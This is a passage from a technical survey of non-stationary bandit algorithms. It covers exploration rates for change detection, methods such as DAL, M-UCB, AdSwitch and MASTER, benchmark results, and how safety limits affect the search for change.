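$$R(\gamma) \approx \gamma T g + \frac{N K n h}{\gamma}.$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives the best rate and the loss at that rate:

$$\gamma^* = \sqrt{\frac{N K n h}{T g}}, \qquad R(\gamma^*) \approx 2\sqrt{N K n h\, T g}.$$

At the best rate, the two total losses are equal. Their sum grows with $\sqrt{KNT}$, as does the best possible worst-case regret. Cao and colleagues derived a rate of the same form for M-UCB by a similar argument, with both losses per round set to their maximum of 1.

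In the running example, K = 2, $N$ = 1 and $h$ = 0.20. Half of the forced rounds go to A at no cost and half to B at a cost of 0.10, so $g$ = 0.05. For the number of trials, a convenient estimate is

$$n \approx \frac{\ln T}{2\Delta^2} = \frac{9.2}{0.18} \approx 50.$$

The best rate is then $\sqrt{20/500} = 0.2$.

| Exploration rate γ | Cost of forced trials | Detection delay (rounds) | Cost of delay | Total |
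|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 2,000 | 400 | 425 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 1,000 | 200 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 250 | 50 | 250 |

At the best rate, the learner loses about 100 through forced trials and about 100 through the delay, compared with 1,000 if it never notices the switch. The earlier estimate of 30 and 30 assumed that 4.5 trials of B were enough to detect the switch. A detector that rarely raises false alarms needs about eleven times as many, which multiplies both losses by a little over three.

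The exact value of γ matters less than its order of magnitude. Doubling or halving the best rate raises the total by only a quarter, but at a tenth of the best rate the learner does not detect the switch before the run ends.

The calculation makes several approximations. It treats $g$ as constant, but B is the best option after the switch, so forced trials of B then add no loss and even reduce the loss during the delay. Once the learner has moved to B, however, each forced trial of A adds 0.20 to the loss. With these effects included, the losses are about 50 before the switch, 90 during the delay and 90 after the alarm, or 230 in all.

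The estimate of $n$ is also optimistic because it assumes a threshold of $\ln T$ and a very long history. With the 85 trials from the worked example, the best rate is 0.26 and the total is about 260. The formula also leaves out false alarms, losses from relearning after the restart, and the learner's own occasional trials of B, which would shorten the delay slightly. Even so, forced exploration is worthwhile here.

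Exploring may not be worthwhile if the switch is smaller. If B rose only to 0.65, a learner that stayed on A would lose 0.05 per round, or 250 by the end of the run. Because the change gap is half as large, the detector would need about 200 trials of B. The best exploration rate and the total loss would both still be about the same, at 0.2 and 200. With the more realistic trial numbers, the learner would do better to ignore the switch. It would also lose about 100 by exploring at this rate if B never changed.

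### Setting the rate without knowing the number of switches

The best rate grows with $\sqrt N$, but the learner does not know $N$. If the example had nine switches of the same kind, the best rate would be 0.6 and the total loss 600. A learner that kept its rate at 0.2 would lose 100 through forced trials and 900 through delays. In general, a learner with a fixed rate that does not depend on $N$ has a loss that grows in proportion to $N$ instead of $\sqrt N$.

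Huang and colleagues show that a constant rate of forced trials must be of order $\sqrt{KN\ln T/T}$ to keep the regret at order $\sqrt{KNT\ln T}$. A rate of higher order adds too much regret from the forced trials themselves, and one of lower order adds too much from delayed detection. CUSUM-UCB and M-UCB therefore need to know the number of switches to achieve their best guarantees. Later methods vary the rate during the run.

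**A rate that rises with each restart.** Besson and colleagues use the number of restarts so far as a substitute for $N$. In the $k$-th stretch between restarts, the rate is

$$\gamma_k = c\,\sqrt{\frac{k K \ln T}{T}}$$

for some constant $c$. If the detector finds every switch and raises no false alarms, the rate never exceeds the one suited to $N+1$ switches, so the forced trials cost no more than order $\sqrt{KNT\ln T}$. The learner explores too little at first and its early delays are too long, but these add up to little. The delay after the $k$-th switch is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, and

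$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \le 2\sqrt{N}.$$

The total delay therefore grows with $\sqrt N$, as it would at the ideal constant rate. Huang and colleagues use the same schedule. One disadvantage is that the rate never falls. A false alarm raises it just as a real switch does, and a burst of early switches leaves it high for the rest of the run, even if the environment then settles.

**A rate that falls with time since the last restart.** Li and colleagues do the opposite. Under diminishing exploration, the learner explores most soon after a restart and spaces the rounds of forced trials further and further apart until the next alarm. When $u$ rounds have passed since the restart, the rate is about

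$$\gamma(u) = \frac{r}{\sqrt{u}}$$

for a constant $r$. Over a stationary stretch of $\ell$ rounds, this adds up to about $2r\sqrt{\ell}$ forced trials. Over $N+1$ stretches with a total length of $T$, the sum is largest when all have the same length, and then it is $2r\sqrt{(N+1)T}$. The delay after a switch is roughly $Kn\sqrt{\ell}/r$, so the delays also add up to order $\sqrt{NT}$. The learner gets the right dependence on $N$ without counting anything.

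With $r = 10$ in the running example, the rate falls to 0.2 after 2,500 rounds and to 0.14 by round 5,000, when B changes. Collecting 50 trials of B then takes about 730 rounds, compared with 500 at a constant rate of 0.2. A change therefore takes longer to detect after a long quiet period, but a constant rate wastes the most trials during such periods.

Li and colleagues proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KNT\log T}$ for diminishing exploration with either the M-UCB detector or the GLR test. In their main simulation, which had 20,000 rounds and five stationary segments, M-UCB with diminishing exploration had the lowest regret, although several competing methods were given the number of segments. The gap was also clear with 100 segments, where switches came too fast to detect reliably. The methods given the number of segments explored at very high rates and still missed many switches,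 whereas diminishing exploration left more rounds for ordinary learning.

### How far apart switches must be

These guarantees assume a minimum time between switches, which depends on the exploration rate because the detector needs K/γ rounds for each trial, both in its reference sample and after a switch. For the schedule that rises with each restart, Huang and colleagues put this minimum at about $\sqrt{T\log T}$ rounds, which allows at most about $\sqrt{T/\log T}$ switches.

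Diminishing exploration has a weaker condition on segment length because the learner explores often soon after a restart. Li and colleagues only require each segment to be long relative to the square root of the previous segment's length. If all segments have similar lengths, a length that grows with a power of $\log T$ is enough.

The constants in these conditions are large. Cao and colleagues require the gap between switches to exceed $w\lceil K/\gamma\rceil$ rounds. With a window of 2,600 rewards, this is more than 5,000 rounds in the running example even if every round is a forced trial, so their theorem does not cover the example. The corresponding condition for GLR-klUCB at γ = 0.2 is well over 10,000 rounds. The worked example needed only about 85 trials of B, or 850 rounds.

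Experiments suggest that the methods also perform well outside the range covered by the proofs. Cao and colleagues tested M-UCB on click data from Yahoo's front page, with six articles, 432,000 rounds and nine stationary segments. With their window of 800, the theorem applies only if every change is at least 0.64, and all the changes were smaller. M-UCB still had at most half the regret of the best competing method.

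One reason is that the proofs assume the learner never recovers after missing a switch. Huang and colleagues measured how many switches the detector missed in a row before finding one, in runs of 100,000 rounds with five options. The average was between two and three when switches were about 1,000 rounds apart or more, and between 17 and 54 when they were only 32 rounds apart.

Near-optimal regret is also possible without the separation condition. Besson and colleagues point to AdSwitch, an earlier algorithm that achieves this and also doesn't need to know $N$. It never drops an option permanently. From time to time, it picks a possible change size at random and tries an eliminated option enough times in a row to detect a change of that size. But its computing time grows with the fourth power of $T$, and GLR-klUCB performed much better in Besson and colleagues' simulations.

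### Detection Augmented Learning

Gerogiannis and colleagues, the same group as Huang and colleagues, presented their extension of the modular design, Detection Augmented Learning (DAL), at the ICML conference in July 2026 and published a longer version in October. DAL takes any bandit algorithm for a fixed environment and any detector that meets certain accuracy requirements, such as the GLR test. It makes forced trials only on a small set of $P$ options, chosen so that any detectable change alters the mean of at least one of them. Each round works as follows:

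1. If the round falls at the start of a cycle of $P/\gamma_k$ rounds, DAL tries the next of the $P$ options and adds the reward to that option's history.
2. If the detector finds a change in that history, DAL clears all histories, restarts the bandit algorithm and moves on to the next rate, $\gamma_{k+1}$.
3. In all other rounds, the bandit algorithm chooses an option and learns from the result.

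The rate again rises with the square root of the number of restarts:

$$\gamma_k = \frac{\sqrt{kP}}{2\sqrt{T}\,\log^2 T}.$$

Let $R_B(t)$ be the regret bound of the chosen bandit algorithm over $t$ rounds in a fixed environment, and $G$ the largest possible loss in one round. Leaving out a factor for problems with side information, DAL's theorem states that

$$R_T = \tilde O\left( (N+1)\,R_B\!\left(\frac{T}{N+1}\right) + G\sqrt{P\,(N+1)\,T} \right),$$

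where $\tilde O$ hides constants and powers of $\log T$.

The first term is the regret from learning. It equals the regret of restarting the bandit algorithm on each of $N+1$ stretches of equal length, which would be necessary even if the switch times were known. The second term is the regret from exploring for change, through both forced trials and detection delays. The regret from false alarms and missed switches is no larger.

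Exploring for change can add little to the regret, as in a linear bandit, where each option is a list of $d$ numbers and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. A good algorithm has regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$ in a fixed environment, so the learning term is of order $d\sqrt{(N+1)T}$. The exploration term is only of order $\sqrt{d(N+1)T}$, because $d$ well-chosen options are enough to reveal any change in the weights. For an ordinary bandit with $K$ unrelated options, both terms are of order $\sqrt{K(N+1)T}$.

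The theorem requires every switch to shift the mean of at least one of the $P$ options by a detectable amount. It also sets a minimum separation: if $\nu_k$ is the time of the $k$-th switch, then

$$\nu_1 > m_1, \qquad \nu_k - \nu_{k-1} \ge \ell_{k-1} + m_k \quad (k \ge 2).$$

Here $m_k$ is the time the forced trials need to collect a reference sample before the $k$-th switch, and $\ell_{k-1}$ is the time they need to reveal the previous switch. DAL does not require either quantity or the number of switches as inputs, but the guarantee depends on them.

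### What the benchmarks test

Gerogiannis and colleagues compared DAL with other methods in nine kinds of bandit problem over 50,000 rounds, averaging 15 runs for each comparison. The problems included linear bandits, choosing sets of items, and finding the peak of a smooth function. Switches came at random intervals, with about 9, 76 or 660 expected per run. They also ran tests with slow drift and on nine data sets from real applications, including processor settings, stock prices and records of COVID-19 trials.

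DAL had lower regret than the competing methods in the simulations with switches. Its advantage was largest when the environment stayed fixed for long stretches. When switches were frequent, it missed more of them and its advantage was smaller. On the real data, DAL was the best or very close to the best.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in tests with five options, 100,000 rounds and 2,000 runs. The table gives the average regret of five methods that all use the klUCB algorithm. The last row is the researchers' own method, which combines klUCB with a GLR test.

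| Method | About 10 switches | About 316 switches | About 3,160 switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| klUCB without detection | 8,541 | 16,292 | 19,556 |
| CUSUM detector | 4,455 | 14,294 | 23,309 |
| M-UCB detector | 3,513 | 12,343 | 23,635 |
| GLR-klUCB | 976 | 6,225 | 13,334 |
| Modular GLR version | 972 | 6,191 | 13,247 |

Adding the GLR test to klUCB reduces regret to roughly a ninth when there are about 10 switches, but only to two-thirds when there are more than 3,000. With that many switches, the two older detectors increase regret, even though they have advance information about the changes. The modular version does as well as GLR-klUCB, so withholding the forced trials from the learner did not visibly hurt performance.

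These results are good evidence for detection and restarts, but much weaker evidence for forced exploration. The modular method's tests set the schedule's constant $c$ to 0.05, which put the first sets of forced trials about 4,000 rounds apart. With ten switches in 100,000 rounds, each option got only a few forced trials between switches, far too few to detect a switch. The detector still found up to 88% of the switches, so it must have relied mainly on the learner's ordinary trials.

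Huang and colleagues also tested forced exploration directly, in 20 runs of ten million rounds. With forced trials, average regret was 20,729 and the detector found 121.8 of about 126 switches. Without them, average regret was 22,260 and the detector found 120.9. They conclude that forced exploration remains useful over long runs, but regret varied so much between runs that a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

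Forced trials were even rarer in DAL's benchmarks. For a linear bandit with ten forced options and 50,000 rounds, the theorem's schedule starts at a rate of about 0.00006, so one cycle would last about 166,000 rounds, more than three times the length of the run. DAL therefore tries the ten options once after each restart and does not return to them on schedule until about ten restarts have shortened the cycle. The theorem also cannot apply to such a run, because it requires several full cycles before the first switch. In the experiments with finitely many options, Gerogiannis and colleagues also let the detector use the learner's ordinary trials. This often led to earlier alarms, but the theorem does not cover it.

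So few forced trials may have been enough because of how the benchmarks generate switches. Most of DAL's simulations redrew all the rewards at each switch, and in the main simulation of Li and colleagues every option's mean changed each time. Such switches nearly always change the reward of the option in use, so passive detection is usually enough. It is not enough in the running example, where the best rate of 0.2 corresponds to $c \approx 4.7$, almost a hundred times the value that worked best for Huang and colleagues.

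## Which options to test for change

In the running example, a switch could go unnoticed only in B, so B was the obvious option to test in the forced trials. With more options, the learner must also decide which ones to test. If one option out of ten improves, a learner that cycles through all ten uses nine out of ten forced trials on options that reveal nothing, so detection takes ten times as long as it would if the learner knew which option to test. It can reduce this waste by leaving out options whose changes must also show up elsewhere, by focusing on options that already show signs of a change, or by ignoring changes that would not alter its choice.

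### Covering sets

DAL makes its forced trials only on a covering set, which is a set of options fixed before the run such that any detectable change shifts the mean of at least one of them. A smaller set takes less time to cycle through, so DAL detects changes faster at the same exploration rate. If the options are unrelated, the set must contain all of them, because a change can affect any one option alone.

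For a linear bandit, whose options are lists of $d$ numbers, Gerogiannis and colleagues use a spanning set. They add options until every remaining option is a linear combination of those chosen, which takes at most $d$ options. The mean of each remaining option is the same combination of the chosen options' means, so any switch must change the mean of at least one chosen option. Ten forced options are therefore enough for 100 options described by ten numbers each.

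Monitoring a spanning set guarantees that some monitored mean will shift when the weights change, but the shift may be small. For example, any two of the options (1, 0), (1, 0.1) and (0, 1) span the third. If the second weight rises by 0.30, the mean of (0, 1) rises by 0.30, the mean of (1, 0.1) rises by 0.03, and the mean of (1, 0) stays the same. The number of trials needed to detect a shift grows with the inverse square of its size, so a learner that monitors only (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) needs about 100 times as many trials of (1, 0.1) as it would need of (0, 1). DAL's theorem therefore needs a separate assumption that the monitored shift is large enough.

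The right set also depends on what the learner observes in each trial. If it picks three items out of twelve and observes a separate result for each, four trials cover every item. If it picks three out of eight and observes only their sum, covering every item is not enough, because a rise in one item can cancel a fall in another. For that problem, DAL monitors eight of the 56 possible triples, chosen to span the rest.

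When the options form a continuous range, the covering set is a grid. Suppose the mean reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and every setting lies within a distance $r$ of some grid point. Both before and after a switch, the reward at a setting then differs from the reward at its nearest grid point by at most $Lr$. If the switch changes the mean at that setting by Δ, the mean at the grid point changes by at least

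$$\Delta - 2Lr.$$

For a single gain between 0 and 1, with $L = 1$ and grid points at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, $r$ is 0.05. If the reward changes by 0.30 at any gain, it changes by at least 0.20 at the nearest grid point. A change of 0.10 may not affect any grid point, since a valley 0.05 deep between two grid points can become a peak 0.05 high while the reward at both points stays the same.

A finer grid reveals smaller changes but takes longer to cycle through. One gain needs 11 grid points at this spacing, while four gains, as on the quadcopter, need $11^4 = 14{,}641$. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested only one- and two-dimensional problems of this type, with nine grid points in each. The spacing has to be set in advance, and the learner can't match it to the smallest change that will occur because it doesn't know how small that change will be.

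For functions described by a kernel, as in SafeOpt, DAL's grid also requires a bound on the function's norm, which determines the slope limit and which engineers can seldom derive. There must also be one setting at which every switch causes a large enough change. All these constructions assume that the learner may try every option in the covering set, but a safety limit can forbid some of those options.

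### Choosing sensors for the shortest delay

A covering set fixes which options the learner tests, but the learner can still choose among them as evidence comes in. *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama, 2021) studies this choice without rewards. A typical case is a surveillance system that can point its sensor at only one place at a time. The learner knows how observations behave before the change and which changes are possible, but not which one will occur or when. It aims to raise the alarm as soon as possible after the change while keeping the probability of an alarm before a set time below δ.

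Their algorithm, the ε-greedy change detector, picks a sensor at random in a fraction γ of the rounds. These rounds supply the data for estimating what has changed. For every possible change θ, the algorithm keeps a score and updates it after each random observation $y$ from sensor $x$:

$$Q(\theta) \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; Q(\theta) + \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the distributions before and after the change. The score rises when the observation fits $p_\theta$ better than $p_0$. In all other rounds, the algorithm uses the sensor that would be most informative if the highest-scoring θ were the true change.

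How informative a sensor is depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(x)$ between its observations after and before the change. Gopalan and colleagues proved that, as δ becomes small, no method can have an expected delay below about

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\max_x D(x)},$$

and that the delay of their algorithm is at most $8/(1-\gamma)$ times this.

Suppose a change shifts one of ten sensors by 1.0 and the other nine by 0.2, and each sensor has noise of variance 1. The divergences are then 0.5 for the first sensor and 0.02 for each of the others. With δ = 0.01, a detector that used only the best sensor would need about 9 rounds. A detector that cycled through all ten would average a divergence of 0.068 per round and need about 68 rounds. The guarantee for the ε-greedy detector at γ = 0.2 is ten times the minimum, or about 92 rounds, so the theorem does not show that it beats a fixed cycle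 in this example. The theorem is useful because its bound depends only on the best sensor, however many uninformative ones there are.

Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Where to Look* that the delay can also grow with the time before the change. Their method, UCB-CuSum, treats each observation's log-likelihood ratio as the reward in a bandit problem, so that the UCB rule favours the sensors with the strongest evidence of a change. Like any bandit in a switching environment, UCB settles on the sensor with the highest average ratio before the change, and it may then rarely try the sensor that the change affects. UCB-CuSum avoids this by discarding the sensor statistics at regular intervals. Its worst-case delay matches the lower bound to first order, without the factor of 8, but each sensor's distributions before and after a change must be known.

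Sensor locations can also be chosen from a continuous range. *FAST* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) observes a function at a few locations in each round. It estimates the shift from recent observations and moves the locations towards places where evidence should accumulate fastest. If the shift is local and has a simple form in a set of basis functions chosen beforehand, the method can concentrate on a small region that a fixed grid would cover thinly.

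### Why the fastest test may cost more reward

The most informative option is not always the best one for a bandit learner to test, because some options lose more reward than others and the learner still has to find the new best option after detecting a change. In quickest change detection, by contrast, every observation carries the same penalty and the task ends when the detector declares a change.

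Suppose a switch raises the mean of option X by 0.30 and that of option Y by 0.20, and that a forced trial costs 0.30 on X but only 0.05 on Y. At any given exploration rate, X reveals the switch sooner, since Y needs 2.25 times as many trials. The earlier calculation showed that the loss at the best rate grows with $\sqrt{ng}$, where $n$ is the number of trials needed and $g$ the cost of each. Since $n$ is proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, the comparison is between

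$$\frac{0.30}{0.30^2} \approx 3.3 \quad\text{for X}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.05}{0.20^2} = 1.25 \quad\text{for Y}.$$

Testing Y instead of X lowers the total loss by about 40%, because the learner can test Y nearly four times as often.

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested whether choosing trials for their information also helps a bandit learner. They replaced DAL's fixed cycle with a rule based on the one in UCB-CuSum and left the schedule of forced trials as it was. The rule divides the forced trials into blocks, which in their experiment were one and a half times the size of the covering set. With ten monitored options, a block has 15 trials. The first ten try each option once, and each of the other five goes to the option with the highest value of

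$$\frac{G_j}{N_j} + s_j\sqrt{\frac{a\log u}{n_j}}.$$

$G_j$ is the likelihood-ratio statistic of option $j$, and $N_j$ is its number of observations since the last restart. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that depends on how much the statistic has been varying ($s_j$), the position in the block ($u$), the option's trials in the block ($n_j$) and a constant ($a$). The formula does not include the cost of a trial.

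The experiment used linear bandits, with 15 runs at the two shorter horizons and 10 at the others. The detector used data only from forced trials, so it could not detect a switch from the learner's ordinary trials.

| Rounds | Regret, fixed cycle | Regret, directed trials | Switches found, fixed cycle | Switches found, directed trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3,055 | 3,083 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
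| 200,000 | 8,176 | 7,775 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| 500,000 | 13,975 | 12,251 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,989 | 18,320 | 13.1 | 13.9 |

The shortest runs averaged 9.3 switches and the longest 15.7. Directing the trials cut the mean detection delay from 1,624 rounds to 1,030 in the shortest runs, and from 7,482 to 3,288 in the longest. Regret fell by 13% in the longest runs but rose slightly in the shortest, even though the learner detected more switches there and detected them faster.

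A rough calculation suggests why. Multiplying the mean delay by the number of switches found gives the total time the learner spent waiting for alarms. In the longest runs, directed trials shortened this by about 52,000 rounds and regret fell by 2,669, or about 0.05 per round saved. In the shortest runs they saved only about 1,800 rounds, which at the same rate would reduce regret by about 90. Other sources of regret can easily cancel a gain of that size. Each switch found leads to another restart, after which the learner must relearn ten weights, and DAL also raises its exploration rate with every restart. The trials themselves may also add more regret, since the rule for choosing them does not take their regret into account. The difference of 28 is in any case less than 1% and may be due to chance.

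Longer runs have longer stretches between switches, so the rule can direct more trials and the learner has more time to benefit from an early alarm. The result may not carry over to DAL's usual setting, where the detector also uses the learner's ordinary trials, which already reveal many switches.

### Testing only for changes that matter

The detectors discussed so far respond to any large enough change in a mean, including harmless ones. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022) point out in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* that a change that leaves an inferior option inferior should hardly affect a good learner. In *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits*, Peng (2026) gives the example of two groups of users whose tastes keep shifting in opposite directions. The best option for both groups together never changes,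 but a learner that resets whenever one group's tastes shift loses reward in proportion to the number of shifts. Peng instead proposes comparing all options briefly at regular intervals, using fresh data from every group, and running a full comparison only if the current choice looks out of date.

Auer, Gajane and Ortner (2019) introduced AdSwitch in *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm*. It matches the precision of its tests to how much regret a change would cause. For each re-test of a discarded option, it draws the change size Δ from a grid such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and the test takes about $1/\Delta^2$ trials. A test for a change of 1/4 takes about 16 trials, and one for 1/16 takes about 256. According to Besson and colleagues, the probability of drawing a size is proportional to Δ, so long tests are rare.

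This choice of probabilities balances the losses. If tests for size Δ start with probability $p\Delta$ in each round, the average wait for one is $1/(p\Delta)$ rounds. An option that has become better than the current choice by Δ costs the learner Δ in each of those rounds, so the expected loss during the wait is

$$\Delta \cdot \frac{1}{p\Delta} = \frac{1}{p},$$

whatever the size of the change. AdSwitch sets $p$ to order $\sqrt{k/(KT)}$, where $k$ starts at 1 and counts the changes detected so far. The waiting losses over $N$ switches then add up to order $\sqrt{KNT}$, the best possible rate. However, AdSwitch still restarts after any change it detects, and its bound grows with the number of all changes, including harmless ones.

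Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, count only significant shifts. A significant shift occurs once every option has, at some point since the last significant shift, stopped being a safe arm in the sense defined earlier. In the running example, B stops being a safe arm early on, and A stops being one about 50 rounds after B's rise, which completes one significant shift. If B had instead moved back and forth between 0.30 and 0.50 a hundred times, there would have been a hundred change-points but no significant shift.

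Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm eliminates options that fall too far behind and brings all of them back for occasional replays. A replay meant to detect a change of size Δ lasts about $K/\Delta^2$ rounds. The regret bound has the same square-root form as AdSwitch's, but with the number of significant shifts in place of the number of changes. The algorithm does not need either number as input.

In a continuous range, a replay also needs a resolution. Nguyen, Gaucher and Vernade (2025), in *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits*, divide the range into $2^d$ equal bins, where $d$ is the depth. Finding a change of size Δ takes about $2^d/\Delta^2$ rounds, so fine bins are expensive, while coarse bins average away narrow peaks. Their algorithm, MDBE, runs replays at several depths:

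- A block of $8^m$ rounds uses $2^m$ bins as its finest division. For $m = 4$, this means 4,096 rounds and 16 bins.
- Within the block, replays at smaller depths start at random times. In this example they last 8 rounds with 2 bins, 64 rounds with 4 bins, or 512 rounds with 8 bins, and the short ones are the most frequent.
- Each trial counts towards every bin that contains it, so replays at different depths can share data.
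- The algorithm restarts when it has eliminated every bin at the finest depth.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that MDBE's regret is of order $\tilde L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for $\tilde L$ significant shifts, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do better in general. Unlike DAL, MDBE can change its grid spacing during a run, and it ignores harmless changes. Nguyen and colleagues did not test it experimentally. Gerogiannis and colleagues later included it in their benchmarks, where DAL had lower regret under abrupt switches. But every switch in the continuous benchmarks moved the peak to a random new place, so MDBE had few harmless changes to ignore.

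Tests for significant shifts compare options with one another, so they do not detect an equal drop in all rewards. This is sensible when only reward matters, but it can be dangerous under a safety limit. If every flight score drops by the same amount, the best gains stay the same, but their score may fall below the limit.

### MASTER and the error in its proof

MASTER, published by Wei and Luo in 2021, runs several copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm over periods of different lengths. It raises an alarm when the copies' results contradict the regret bound for a fixed environment, rather than monitoring individual options. The longest copy covers a whole block of $2^n$ rounds. MASTER also divides the block into periods of length $2^m$ for each smaller $m$, and starts a fresh copy in some of them at random. The shortest copy scheduled for the current round makes the choice, while the others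 pause. Because a fresh copy has no old data, it tries options that the longer copies have abandoned.

If the average regret of the base algorithm falls as $1/\sqrt t$, a period of length $2^m$ gets a copy with probability $\sqrt{2^m/2^n}$. A block of 1,024 rounds has 64 periods of 16 rounds, and about eight of them get a fresh copy. Two tests use the results:

- **Test 1** raises an alarm if a copy that has just finished earned much more than MASTER's lowest estimate of the best reward so far in the block. This suggests that some option has improved.
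- **Test 2** raises an alarm if the average reward in the block is far below these estimates, which suggests that the options in use have become worse.

How much is too much depends on thresholds from the regret analysis. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, which appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2025, showed that these thresholds are too high for any practical run. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the difference in Test 1 can never exceed 1. The test can therefore raise an alarm only if

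$$54\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\log(T/\delta) \le \sqrt{T},$$

which requires at least 1.24 billion rounds. In a run of 100,000 rounds, the threshold is at least 35. Test 2 has a threshold a third as high, and the same calculation gives a minimum of about 80 million rounds. With the settings that Wei and Luo propose for two options, the figure of 1.24 billion rises to 143 billion. Without alarms, MASTER amounts to restarting at random. Its regret bound is also larger than the greatest possible regret for any run of up to $4\times10^{14}$ rounds.

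These results left open whether MASTER's bound holds for extremely long runs. In April 2026, *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli) reported an error in the proof. At the start of each block, MASTER uses independent random draws to decide which periods will get a fresh copy. One step of the proof uses the probability that a copy starts in a given round, conditional on the block still running. But a copy can trigger an alarm that ends the block, so whether the block is still running depends on the draws. The condition therefore changes the draws' probabilities and makes them dependent, while the proof treats them as unchanged and independent. Gerogiannis and colleagues also found that removing the condition does not give the required probability, and they doubt that there is an easy repair. The error leaves the bound unproven but does not show that it is false.

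The critics belong to the group that developed DAL, a competing method, but anyone can check the threshold calculation by hand. AdSwitch's bound is older than MASTER and does not depend on it.

DARLING itself monitors means directly. It is a method for reinforcement learning, where actions also affect which state the system enters next. Every so often, it runs an episode of random actions and uses the results only to detect changes in rewards and transitions. The basic version, with finitely many states, has to monitor every combination of state, action and step, because a change may affect only one combination. It also relies on the random actions reaching every relevant state often enough, since it cannot detect a change in a state it never visits.

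## How a safety limit restricts and reprices the search for change

So far, a poor choice in the running example has only reduced the learner's reward. A safety limit now also rules out trials of any option whose mean is below 0.40. The learner knows that options A and B, with means of 0.60 and 0.50, are safe at the start. A third option, C, has a mean of 0.30, so the learner may not use it. The exploration rate γ is 0.2, and the learner splits its forced trials equally between A and B. In all other rounds it plays A. One option's mean changes after round 5,000 of 10,000, and the detector needs about 50 trials of an option to find a change of 0.30.

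### A forbidden option becomes the best

If C rises from 0.30 to 0.90, it becomes safe and the best option. The learner still gets rewards only from A and B, which have not changed, so its data look the same as they would if C had not risen. A higher exploration rate doesn't help, because it only changes how the learner divides its trials between A and B. By the end of the run, the learner has earned about 1,550 less reward than it would have by playing C.

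Whether this counts as a failure depends on the benchmark. Berkenkamp and colleagues count only settings that a safe learner could reach from its initial safe set, so the learner has lost nothing by their standard, but dynamic regret includes the 1,550.

The learner can detect C's rise if the options are linked. In a linear bandit, let A be (1, 0), B (0, 1) and C (−2, 3). With weights of 0.60 and 0.50, C's mean is

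$$3 \times 0.50 - 2 \times 0.60 = 0.30.$$

If the second weight rises to 0.70, B rises to 0.70 and C to 0.90. B changes by only 0.20, so the detector needs about 115 trials of B, which take about 1,150 rounds. After the alarm, the learner can also show that C is safe without trying it. With bounds of two standard errors, a little over 50 new trials each of A and B are typically enough to put C's lower bound above 0.40.

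Smoothness is a weaker link. The earlier grid bound, $\Delta - 2Lr$, still applies, but $r$ is now the distance to the nearest permitted setting, which may be large. If C lies 0.3 from A and $L = 1$, C's rise of 0.60 guarantees a change of

$$0.60 - 2 \times 0.30 = 0$$

at A. C can therefore become the best option while A stays at 0.60. The covering sets of Gerogiannis and colleagues can fail in the same way.

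A limit can also permit a test but restrict its strength. In *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults*, Münster, Brøndt and colleagues (2026) simulated a chain of six masses joined by springs. They looked for small losses of stiffness by adding a probing force to the normal load, and capped the power of the probe to keep the system safe. They set the detector's false-alarm rate at 5%.

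When three known springs lost 0.5% of their stiffness early in a 16-second run, the detector found the fault in 62% of runs from the normal load alone and in 100% with a probe planned in advance. When one unknown spring lost 0.5% under a drifting load, the detector found the fault in only 15% of runs from the normal load and 68% with the best probe. Even a probe designed for the damaged spring raised this to only 88%. Larger faults hardly needed a probe, since the detector found a 5% loss from the normal load in nearly every run.

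Münster and colleagues also show that, for a known fault, a probe planned in advance can achieve the best result by using the full permitted power at every step. A tighter cap therefore reduces the evidence that even the best such probe can give the detector.

### The option in use becomes unsafe

Suppose instead that A falls from 0.60 to 0.30. The learner plays A in about 90% of rounds, so the detector gets its 50 trials in about 56 rounds, and all 50 are unsafe. The learner loses only about 10 in reward, because the best safe option is now B, at 0.50, so the switch would look almost harmless if judged by regret alone.

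The exploration rate does not affect the number of unsafe trials, because the detector needs those trials as evidence. A more sensitive detector would need fewer. Each new trial of A adds about $2\Delta^2 = 0.18$ to the likelihood-ratio statistic. Cutting the permitted false-alarm probability to a tenth raises the threshold by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, which adds about 13 unsafe trials.

The delay is longest when the safe optimum lies close to the limit, because a small drop is then enough to make the option unsafe, and small drops are the hardest to detect. If A had a mean of 0.45 that fell to 0.35, the change gap would be only 0.10 and detection would take about 460 unsafe trials.

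Detecting a change does not always end the danger. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure after a change: the learner obeys an outdated constraint, or it has the right constraint but cannot adapt its behaviour in time.

Robots that compute their safe states from a model face a similar delay. A robot's safety function marks the states it can safely occupy. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for updating this function when the robot senses a new obstacle or wind. The paper proves that the updates eventually produce a valid function, but until then the old one may mark unsafe states as safe.

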